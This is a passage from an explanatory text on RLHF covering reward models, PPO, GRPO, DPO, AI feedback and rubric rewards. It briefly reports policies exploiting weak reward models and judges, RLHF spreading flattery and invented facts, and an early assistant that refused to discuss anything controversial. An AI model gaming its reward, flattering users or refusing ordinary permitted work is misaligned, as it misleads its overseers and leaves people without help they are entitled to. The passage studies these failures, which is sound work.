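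Sampling four answers independently, the usual practice, produced at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. When an AI judge supplied the preferences, models fine-tuned on the independent samples barely moved towards the target values, while those trained on the varied samples beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

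Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used varied answers to collect Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. Raters explained 44% of their choices, and the median rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

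Hiring raters in many more countries would be expensive. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from an existing survey of values. It uses language models to turn the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs. For a respondent who said that family matters more than leisure, a model might write a request for advice about a family duty, with one answer that fits this view and one that doesn't.

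Some of the national differences remained after this process. For five countries, a simple classifier could identify a person's country 89% of the time from their survey answers and 78% of the time from the generated pairs, compared with 20% by guessing. But the people surveyed never saw the requests or the answers, so the data contain a model's predictions of what they would prefer.

### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

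A reward model can output a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. One version predicts an average and a variance, so an answer that people either love or hate gets a high variance. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data from Bai and colleagues, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They pooled the labels without marking which criterion each rater had used.

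They then used prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer and judged it by the bottom of that range did so for only 13.4%. Using the average score instead raised the figure to 32.1%, worse than the standard model, so the improvement came from caution about divisive answers. Judging by the bottom of the range slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

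Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models could recognise divisive pairs, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Standard reward models scored slightly below 0.5, even when trained on every rater's label. Models that predicted a spread reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Those scores are good enough to help choose which pairs to send to more raters, but the models would miss many divisive pairs. A spread also can't recover the 3 in the loan example, because the comparisons don't contain it.

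If the developer knows which group a user belongs to, it can train a separate reward model for each group. The loan example shows what this could gain:

| What the policy does | Benefit to the 60% | Benefit to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A, as pooled comparisons suggest | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always gives B | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Gives A 75% of the time, whoever asks | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
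| Gives each group its own answer | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

The third row shows the best result a single policy can achieve for whichever group gains least, which is the objective of the MaxMin-RLHF method.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of five countries, using DPO rather than separate reward models. These policies matched independent measurements of each country's values more closely than strong alternatives did, with errors up to 27.7% smaller. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the adapted answers more typical of their country's values. They weren't asked which answer they would rather receive, and the researchers chose prompts on which the models differed most. A national model also averages over the variety that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found within every country.

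Personal reward models avoid averaging across raters but need data from each user. One person rarely makes enough comparisons to train a whole model, so a developer can share most of the model across users and fit a small part for each. For example, the shared part might score a letter for warmth, directness and length, and the personal part would be three weights, one for each score.

Even without personal models, recording which choices came from the same person helps distinguish indifference from disagreement. If each person makes one comparison and the result is 50–50, everyone may be indifferent, or two equal groups may have strong opposing preferences. If each person answers twice, indifferent people will often switch and people with firm preferences won't. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to determine the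 mix of preferences in a population.

The theory of personal reward models is more developed than the evidence for them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists personalisation, MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning as ways to make the choice between people's preferences explicit, but notes that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

Another approach is to let people agree on guidelines before anyone rates an answer. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. Voting on principles is more open than pooling labels, but it still combines conflicting preferences, and someone has to interpret the winning principles when they clash. Voters could easily approve both "be supportive" and "be honest", and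 raters could still disagree about the letter. PRISM found only a weak link between people's general principles and their reasons for particular choices, which suggests that voters might not like the answers their own rules produce.

### One published standard or many personal ones

A single published standard lets people read how a model should behave and check whether it does. Raters can work from one guide, and everyone who asks about chest pain is told the same warning signs. But somebody has to choose the standard, and people who wanted something else lose out. In the loan example, even the best single answer yields a benefit of 1.2, a third less than the available 1.8.

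Personalisation can recover some of that loss. The case is strongest for length and format, which were among the most common apparent causes of disagreement and can vary between users without hurting anyone. Ghafouri and colleagues raise the main objection by asking whether people have stable preferences to learn. If someone would reverse a third of their choices three days later, a personal reward model may mostly be fitting noise. Personalisation also requires the developer to keep a record of each user's tastes, and it could teach the policy to flatter people.

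Developers could therefore personalise style while keeping one standard for facts and safety. This would not settle questions of value, such as whether advice about the brother should appeal to family duty. The response could start with a question to the user, but then the 60% who only wanted a letter would have to answer it first.

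## Fitting a reward model and training against it

A developer with preference pairs needs a formula that turns choices into scores and a procedure that uses the scores to improve the policy. To illustrate both, suppose the policy answers the request about the brother in only three ways. It asks questions 50% of the time, writes a finished letter 30% of the time, and lectures the user about lending money to relatives 20% of the time.

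### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer gives a single number instead of predicting a token. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two such scores into the probability of a preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the letter scores 2 and the questions score 1, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer the letter 73% of the time. The loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the rater picks the letter and −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if the rater picks the questions. A model that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.69 either way.

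Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss. Each vote for the letter widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave to the other outcome. Each vote for the questions narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 73% of raters choose the letter, these effects cancel and the gap stays at 1. If 90% choose it, the gap grows to ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A single score therefore doesn't measure an answer's quality on an absolute scale, and scores for different prompts have no common zero. Chang and colleagues ran one public reward model over several data sets. In one, the preferred answers averaged 17.1 and the rejected ones 12.1, while in another the averages were −4.2 and −8.4. They warn against using these numbers to rank the data sets.

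The lack of a fixed zero point also affects their length penalty, which lowered the score of an over-long answer only if that score was positive. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predicted preferences the same but change which answers were penalized.

### What the formula assumes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number captures everything that matters about an answer. Suppose the lecture scores 0, the questions score 1 and the letter scores 2. The questions then beat the lecture 73% of the time, and the letter beats the questions at the same rate. The letter must beat the lecture 88% of the time, because the gap between them is 2. Real raters may not be this consistent. They might prefer the letter to the questions because it is finished, and the questions to the lecture because they are tactful, but still split evenly between the letter and the lecture.

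The exact curve is a convention. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe a wider family of models in which any rising, symmetric curve can turn a score difference into a probability. Bradley–Terry is the one developers use most.

There is some evidence that a single number can reasonably summarize an answer's quality. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection had people rate answers on nine qualities, including coverage, focus and tone, and also say which answer they preferred overall. One underlying factor explained most of the variation in the ratings and correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. However, the same people gave both kinds of rating, so someone who liked an answer may have rated it higher on everything. Coverage also mattered most when the model was weak, and focus mattered more as it improved, so a score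 fitted to early answers would gradually become less accurate.

### Checking a reward model

Developers usually set aside some preference pairs and measure how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. This held-out accuracy shows whether the model generalises to new pairs or has only memorised its training data. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so small differences between reward models may be due to chance.

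Disagreement between raters limits the reward model's accuracy. If each rater finds the better answer 84% of the time, as in the earlier estimate based on 73% agreement, a perfect reward model would match a single rater's label on only 84% of pairs. A model that scored higher might be copying the raters' shared mistakes.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between scores. A reward model that gives the letter 2 and the questions 1 is as accurate as one that gives them 20 and 10, but the second is far too confident if only 73% of raters prefer the letter. Held-out loss penalizes this overconfidence, averaging 0.58 for the gap of 1 and about 2.7 for the gap of 10. Developers can also check calibration by taking the pairs with a predicted preference of about 73% and counting how often raters agreed.

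None of these checks shows how well the reward model will judge the answers the policy writes later. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this with short stories. They trained a large model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as preferred, and used this model as a fixed reference. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges to match its verdicts, some answering immediately and others reasoning first.

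The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing policies, the policies trained with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The researchers rated the policies in Elo, a rescaled Bradley–Terry score in which a 174-point gap corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-rated policy. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the immediate judge's policy peaked at 961 and the reasoning judge's at 803. By step 460, the reasoning judge's policy had fallen to 501, below the 542 reached with a reasoning judge that had no special training.

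The reference model produced these ratings, and no person read the policies' stories. The reference model also answered without reasoning, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges that did the same. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, and a small follow-up with another reference model was inconclusive. Still, the result is a good reason to try a reward model in a short training run and have people compare the resulting answers before relying on its accuracy.

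### Reward minus a charge for drifting

A policy trained only to maximise reward would end up always writing the letter. With real answers, it could also drift towards text unlike anything the raters judged, where the reward model's errors are largest. Developers therefore often subtract a KL penalty:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of ln(policy's probability / starting model's probability). If the probability of the letter rises from 0.30 to 0.59, the logarithm for that letter is about 0.67. A larger β increases the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

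The best possible policy has an exact formula:

new probability = starting probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the products for all the answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, the products are 0.5 × e¹ ≈ 1.36 for the questions, 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22 for the letter and 0.2 × e⁰ = 0.20 for the lecture. Z is therefore about 3.78.

| | Starting model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Always the letter |
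|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (reward 1) | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Letter (reward 2) | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Lecture (reward 0) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.10 | 1.53 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 1.20 |

No policy does better, because the objective equals β ln Z − β × KL(policy, best policy). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy matches the formula. With β = 1, that maximum is ln 3.78 ≈ 1.33. The starting model gets 1.10. A policy that always writes the letter gets 2.00 − 1.20 = 0.80, so at this β, leaving the starting model unchanged is better than training it to always write the letter.

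The formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an answer that model never writes stays at zero probability. In practice, an answer it almost never writes has the same problem. Reflection's model rarely admitted at first when it didn't know a fact, so the company used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to abstain before rewarding it for abstaining at the right times.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the formula also spreads any trait that is more common among high-scoring answers. If finished letters contain more invented facts than questions do, raising the share of letters makes invented facts more common, even if no rater liked the invented facts.

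*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. At β = 0.1, the best policy in the example would ask a question in only about one of every 13,000 answers. If reward gaps are this large, the penalty does little to preserve variety in the best policy, and the trained policy may stay varied only because training stops before reaching the best one. Values of β are hard to compare between papers because reward scales differ and some authors, including Shapira and colleagues, use β for the inverse quantity.

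A developer can use a reward model to improve answers without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws several answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. With four draws, the kept answer in the example is a letter 76% of the time, questions 24% and a lecture only 0.2%. But every request takes four times as much computation to answer.

### PPO

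Nobody can calculate Z for a real model, because there are too many possible answers. Developers instead sample answers and improve the policy in small steps. In *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the online book on RLHF, Lambert describes each step as the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make an answer more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the answer was. That number is usually an advantage, which is how much better the answer did than expected.

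Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method behind the early RLHF assistants, estimates what to expect with a fourth model. Besides the policy, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model, it trains a value model, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes a batch of answers, and the system records the probability of each token.
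2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The system subtracts the KL penalty by comparing the policy's probabilities with those of the frozen copy.
3. The value model predicts the reward at each point in the answer. For the prompt alone, a good prediction is 1.1, the starting model's average. A letter with a reward of 2 therefore has an advantage of 0.9, and a lecture has one of −1.1.
4. The policy's parameters change so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, within a limit.
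5. After a few such updates, the developer discards the batch and samples new answers from the updated policy.

The value model can assign credit to individual parts of an answer. Suppose a lecturing answer begins "Lending to family rarely ends well" and the predicted reward drops from 1.1 to 0.3. That sentence then receives a credit of −0.8, and the rest of the answer receives only −0.3 in total.

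The limit in step 4 is called clipping. PPO divides each token's new probability by the probability it had when the policy wrote the answer. With a typical limit of 0.2, if a token started at 0.30, PPO stops rewarding increases above 0.36 for a good token and decreases below 0.24 for a bad one. Clipping limits the change in one round, but many small changes could still add up, so the KL penalty limits the total drift from the starting model.

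The value model is another large language model to store and train. It also has to be accurate, because a poor prediction makes an ordinary answer look like a success or a failure.

### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek developed, is the method behind the group comparison in *DeepSeek-R1*. It needs no value model, because the other answers to the same prompt show what to expect:

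1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt.
2. The reward model scores each of them.
3. The system subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The results are the advantages.
4. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.
5. The policy makes a clipped update, as in PPO. Developers can also add a KL penalty.

Suppose the policy writes questions, a letter, a lecture and questions again, with rewards of 1, 2, 0 and 1. The average is 1, so the differences from the average are 0, 1, −1 and 0. The standard deviation is √((0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4) ≈ 0.71. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0.

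Subtracting the average suits Bradley–Terry rewards because their zero point is arbitrary. If the reward model scored every answer to this prompt 10 points higher, the advantages would be the same.

Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier. Rewards of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 give the same advantages as 1, 2, 0 and 1. If a program correctly marks answers as 0 or 1, any difference within a group is real. But a reward model's scores for four letters of nearly equal quality may differ mostly because of noise, and GRPO gives those differences just as much weight in training.

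Dividing by the standard deviation also cancelled the effect of a bonus used to train judges in the short-story study. Raychev and colleagues gave a judge a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus of 1 if its majority verdict was correct whichever story came first. Within a group, either every correct verdict received the bonus or none did. When awarded, the bonus therefore doubled every non-zero reward, and the division cancelled the doubling. The researchers report that the bonus had essentially no effect on training.

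GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes as a crude way to assign credit. If a letter scores well despite an invented job loss, GRPO makes the invented sentence more likely along with the good ones. Only higher-scoring letters without the invention could correct this. Rewarding each step separately would be more precise, but DeepSeek abandoned an early attempt at this while developing R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives three reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, intermediate steps are hard to check, and policies exploit the model that judges them.

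Reflection found a way to estimate which habits GRPO will strengthen. In its formula, how fast a habit spreads depends on the extra reward it earns and on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that already have it. For the same extra reward, a habit found in half of the answers spreads about 25 times as fast, measured in log-odds, as one found in 1%. A habit that earns no extra reward stays at its starting level. A related formula for the reward itself, fitted on one run, predicted gains that correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Reflection used such forecasts to find unwanted habits, like needless formatting, and changed the data or the reward before those habits spread.

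### DPO

DPO can do without a separate reward model because it turns the formula for the best policy around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

reward = β × ln(best policy's probability / starting probability) + β × ln Z

Z is still impossible to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the Z terms cancel:

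reward of A − reward of B = β × [ln(A's new probability / A's starting probability) − ln(B's new probability / B's starting probability)]

This holds in the example with β = 1. The letter's probability rose from 0.30 to 0.587, and ln(0.587/0.30) ≈ 0.67. The questions' probability fell from 0.50 to 0.360, and ln(0.360/0.50) ≈ −0.33. The difference between the two logarithms is 1, the same as the gap between the rewards, so the two policies' probabilities alone imply that 73% of raters prefer the letter.

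DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on it directly. The policy is identical to the starting model at first, so the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. When a rater has preferred the letter, training raises the letter's probability relative to that of the questions. The developer needs only two models, the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model, and the policy doesn't have to write any answers during training.

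In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same best policy, but the derivation assumes that the comparisons cover all the answers that matter. Suppose the data only compare letters with questions. The DPO loss then depends on the ratio of their probabilities, which is about 1.63 in the best policy, and not on how often the policy writes a lecture. A policy with 59% letters, 36% questions and 5% lectures has the same loss as one with 31% letters, 19% questions and 50% lectures, so training on the fixed set would not distinguish them. If the second policy wrote fresh answers during training, half of them would be lectures and would lose their comparisons.

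### Fresh answers or a fixed set

DPO can also use fresh answers. In each round of on-policy DPO, the current policy writes two answers to each prompt, a judge picks one, and the policy trains on the result. Kim and colleagues analysed how much this helps.

Their explanation is based on coverage, which is roughly how well the answers in the data represent those the best policy would write. If the best policy mostly writes letters and the data contain few letters, coverage is poor. With a fixed set, poor coverage multiplies the number of comparisons needed, and cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many comparisons. With fresh answers, each round brings the policy closer to the best one, so the next round's data have better coverage. Greater precision still takes more comparisons, but poor coverage adds to the number needed mainly in the early rounds. The proof assumes that preferences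 follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that the policy has a simplified form, and that each round is large enough.

They also experimented with an 8-billion-parameter chat model, using a reward model to pick the preferred answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the starting model's length-corrected win rate was 32.0%. Three passes of DPO over a fixed set raised it to 41.3%. Three rounds with fresh answers raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. In a smaller experiment on summaries, the policy trained on the fixed set stopped improving early and then got worse, while the on-policy version kept improving.

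Some of this advantage may come from having more labelled data. In the summary experiment, the fixed version used the first round's data five times, so the on-policy version trained on about five times as many distinct labelled pairs. The fixed version shows what happens when a developer can't get new labels.

Sampling fresh answers doesn't require changing the starting model in the KL penalty, and Kim and colleagues warn against replacing it with the latest policy each round. With that replacement, a second round at β = 1 in the example would multiply the probabilities by e^reward again, giving the β = 0.5 column of the table. After five rounds, the policy would write the letter 99% of the time. Kim and colleagues tested REBEL, a method that updates its reference in this way. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A corrected version was still improving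 in the fifth round, when its win rate was 44.1%.

A model usually labels the fresh answers. PPO, GRPO and on-policy DPO with a reward model all avoid stale answers, but the reward model is still fitted to a fixed set of human choices. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Flip Side of RLHF* that the reward model becomes least reliable on the answers that the improving policy writes most often.

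One method updates the reward model without new human labels by adding a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. New answers that score well above this prediction count as good examples, those well below count as bad ones, and the reward model is trained to separate them further. Its average accuracy on six tests rose only from 76.0% to 77.3%, but policies trained with it improved more, from 51.7% to 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 30.2% to 33.9% on Arena-Hard. The method can sharpen distinctions the reward model already makes, but it can't detect when the model's scores are wrong. If the model wrongly gives a high score to a letter with an invented job loss, that letter would count as a good example.

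### What current training runs use

Recent published runs mostly sample new answers from the model during training, and they often use GRPO. GRPO needs less memory than PPO, and developers can use the same system for checkable tasks by changing only the source of the reward. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) with GRPO. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the company ran RLHF as a separate stage after training on verifiable rewards.

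The reward model has changed more than the algorithm. Many developers now use a generative reward model, an AI judge that writes out its verdict, often after reasoning about the answers. NVIDIA cites several studies in which such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models, which makes them harder to exploit. But *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that stronger policies still found weaknesses, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the policy. NVIDIA therefore built a larger reward model from the Ultra model.

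A generative reward model often compares two answers, but GRPO needs a single score for each. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes comparing every pair of answers in a group, which would take 120 comparisons for sixteen answers. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA instead compared each answer with one fixed answer from another model, which would take sixteen.

| Training run | Reward model | What it compares each answer with | Control on length |
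|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Bradley–Terry | Nothing, since it scores answers one at a time | Penalty on over-long answers |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Generative | Every other answer in the group | Adjusted rewards and a bonus for good short answers |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Generative | A fixed answer from another model | Small penalty on long reasoning |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Generative | A fixed answer from another model | Penalty on long final answers |

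Reflection's reward model rated each answer against the fixed answer on a five-level scale, from strongly worse to strongly better. When Reflection had the model score each answer on its own, the scores in each group covered only about a quarter of the range. Reflection also kept the two answers in the same order throughout a group. Any bias toward the answer shown first then shifts every score in the group by about the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes most of it.

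The fixed answer has to be hard to beat. Against a weak one, all the policy's answers get the top level, so the policy has no differences within the group to learn from. Reflection found that answers from mid-sized models became too easy to beat by the end of training. In its final run, ratings from a separate AI judge that it had calibrated on human choices rose throughout. The judge predicted that people would prefer the finished model to GLM-5.2, another open model, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time.

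Some runs leave out the KL penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training without one on tasks that a program or a rubric could score. The researchers used CISPO, a newer relative of PPO that limits each token's weight in an update instead of cutting off the update. There is less reason to stay close to the starting model when a program can check answers reliably, because code that passes good tests is just as correct however far the policy has moved. The researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters, which probably limits how much the model can change.

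Reflection and NVIDIA trained separate teachers, using RLHF for the conversation teacher, and then combined them into one final model, as DeepSeek did with its specialist models for V4. The final model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token by lowering the KL divergence between them. Reflection used no reward in this step, so its final model learned what raters preferred by imitating a teacher that had trained on the reward.

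## Using written criteria and AI judges to stretch human effort

Human comparisons are slow to collect and become less useful as the policy changes. Developers can use fewer of them by having an AI judge compare the answers, or by having people write down what a good answer needs and an AI judge check every answer against that list. In both cases, training depends on how the AI judge interprets its instructions as well as on what people want.

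### From constitutional AI to AI feedback

Anthropic's early assistant learned from its raters to dodge difficult subjects. Crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human labels for harmlessness with about ten written principles. Their method had two stages:

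1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful advice, criticises its own answer in the light of one principle, and rewrites it. After several rounds, the developers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
2. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each such prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. A reward model learns from these choices and from human choices about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then works as it does in RLHF.

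For example, when a user asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model first named an app. It then criticised its answer because getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy, and revised the answer to advise against it.

Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human harmlessness labels. But their instructions were to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so the test favoured the kind of reply the method was designed to produce. Ten principles are much easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, but the researchers admit they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, which gave a few people a lot of influence over the result.

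*Constitutional AI* didn't compare human and AI labels directly. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did so at Google, using the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained one reward model on human choices and another on an AI judge's choices between the same answers. The judge read each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers averaged its probabilities, so a label could be 60–40 instead of all or nothing. People then evaluated the policies:

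| Human evaluation | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the supervised model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the supervised model | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on summaries and helpfulness could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Using both together did no better than using human labels alone.

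They also tried training without a reward model, using the AI judge's score from 1 to 10 for each new answer as the reward. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the supervised model 74% of the time. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the same judging methods later made rubric rewards possible.

The statistical account of the field, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats AI labels as substitutes for human labels, with their own bias. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this bias, just as it doesn't remove errors that human raters share.

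### What the same money buys

Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same number of comparisons, but developers usually have a fixed budget. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared human and synthetic data at equal cost.

The synthetic data came from a two-step process. First, an 8-billion-parameter model played an invented user, wrote a conversation, and gave two candidate replies to the last message. For summaries, it wrote a post and two summaries. A 32-billion-parameter model then judged each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. Each example cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries. Judging accounted for about 99% of the cost because the judge read and wrote so much text.

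For human data, the researchers used existing collections and assumed a price of $1.30 per example. They based this on an earlier project in which crowd workers had cost at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. The two prices lead to very different amounts of data:

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic examples, helpfulness | Synthetic examples, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | About 9,800 | About 5,200 |
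| $1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 | About 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Banerjee and colleagues trained base versions of Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then used DPO on the pairs. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 prompts.

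On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and on summaries it came within the first $100. Spending more brought little further improvement and sometimes made results worse. Between the two largest budgets, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. One small model had written all the examples and one judge had labelled them, so later examples probably added little that was new.

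By contrast, models trained on HelpSteer3, the best human source for helpfulness, stayed close to their starting level with up to $1,000 of data. With $13,000 of data, Llama and Qwen overtook their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not. On summaries, human data didn't catch up with synthetic data for any model. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with $300 of human data, then rose to 52% with $13,000, still well below its best result from synthetic data.

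The quality of human data also varied. The Stanford Human Preferences data set infers preferences from Reddit comment scores instead of asking people which answer is more helpful. Every model trained on it eventually became worse than it was before the training. Reddit scores reflect jokes, visibility and a community's habits as well as helpfulness, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies. Filtering by subject and score didn't solve the problem.

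Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures of human and synthetic data by splitting $13,000 in several ways, from 95% human and 5% synthetic to 99% and 1%. On average, none of the mixtures beat the better of the two sources used alone. For Llama on summaries, the mixtures had win rates of 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for human data and 72% for synthetic data. But although the 95–5 split spent most of the money on human data, it bought about 64,000 synthetic helpfulness examples and only 9,500 human ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about more careful mixtures, such as sending people only the pairs where the AI judge's confidence is low. The researchers leave targeted human data to future work.

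These results come from small models, and the researchers updated only a small set of added parameters. DPO on a fixed dataset also differs from reinforcement learning on newly generated answers. A stronger model could write better synthetic data and raise the point at which that data stops helping.

The AI judge is a more serious limitation, because models trained on an AI's choices may have an advantage when another AI scores them. Length doesn't seem to explain the result, since the models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter answers on average. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Fifty comparisons are too few to reveal a modest bias towards synthetic data.

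For a developer with a few hundred dollars, synthetic data is still clearly the better purchase. With $13,000, the better choice depends on the task, the model and the source of the human data.

### Turning criteria into a reward

A rubric states the reasons for a verdict in advance, so people can read and correct them, whereas an ordinary AI label, like a human choice between two answers, doesn't show the reasons behind it.

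*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score broad qualities such as accuracy, from atomic ones, which break quality down into yes-or-no statements. With an atomic rubric, an AI judge checks each statement and a weighted sum gives the reward:

reward = total weight of the criteria the answer meets / total weight of all the criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which each describe an error, had a weight of 0.9, which an answer earned by avoiding the error.

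One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A full correction would take 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for dissolved salts), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

Suppose the policy writes two answers. The dangerous answer lists the patient's weight and blood values, notes that his severe acidosis needs caution, works out the 780 mEq correctly, and then recommends giving all of it. The safe answer is two sentences that recommend 150 mEq over four hours and explain that a faster correction could cause complications.

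| Criterion, in short | Weight | Dangerous answer | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Notes severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
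| Avoids giving the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The rewards are 2.0/5.3 ≈ 0.38 for the dangerous answer and 2.6/5.3 ≈ 0.49 for the safe one. The order is right, but the gap is small for two answers of such different value. If the judge gave credit on the fourth criterion for the steps to 780 mEq alone, without also requiring the lower dose, the dangerous answer would get 2.7/5.3 ≈ 0.51, more than the safe one.

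Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give the answer one score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, though it is harder to see where the score comes from.

To find out who should write the rubrics, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. They tested it on 1,000 others:

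| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's score, with no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
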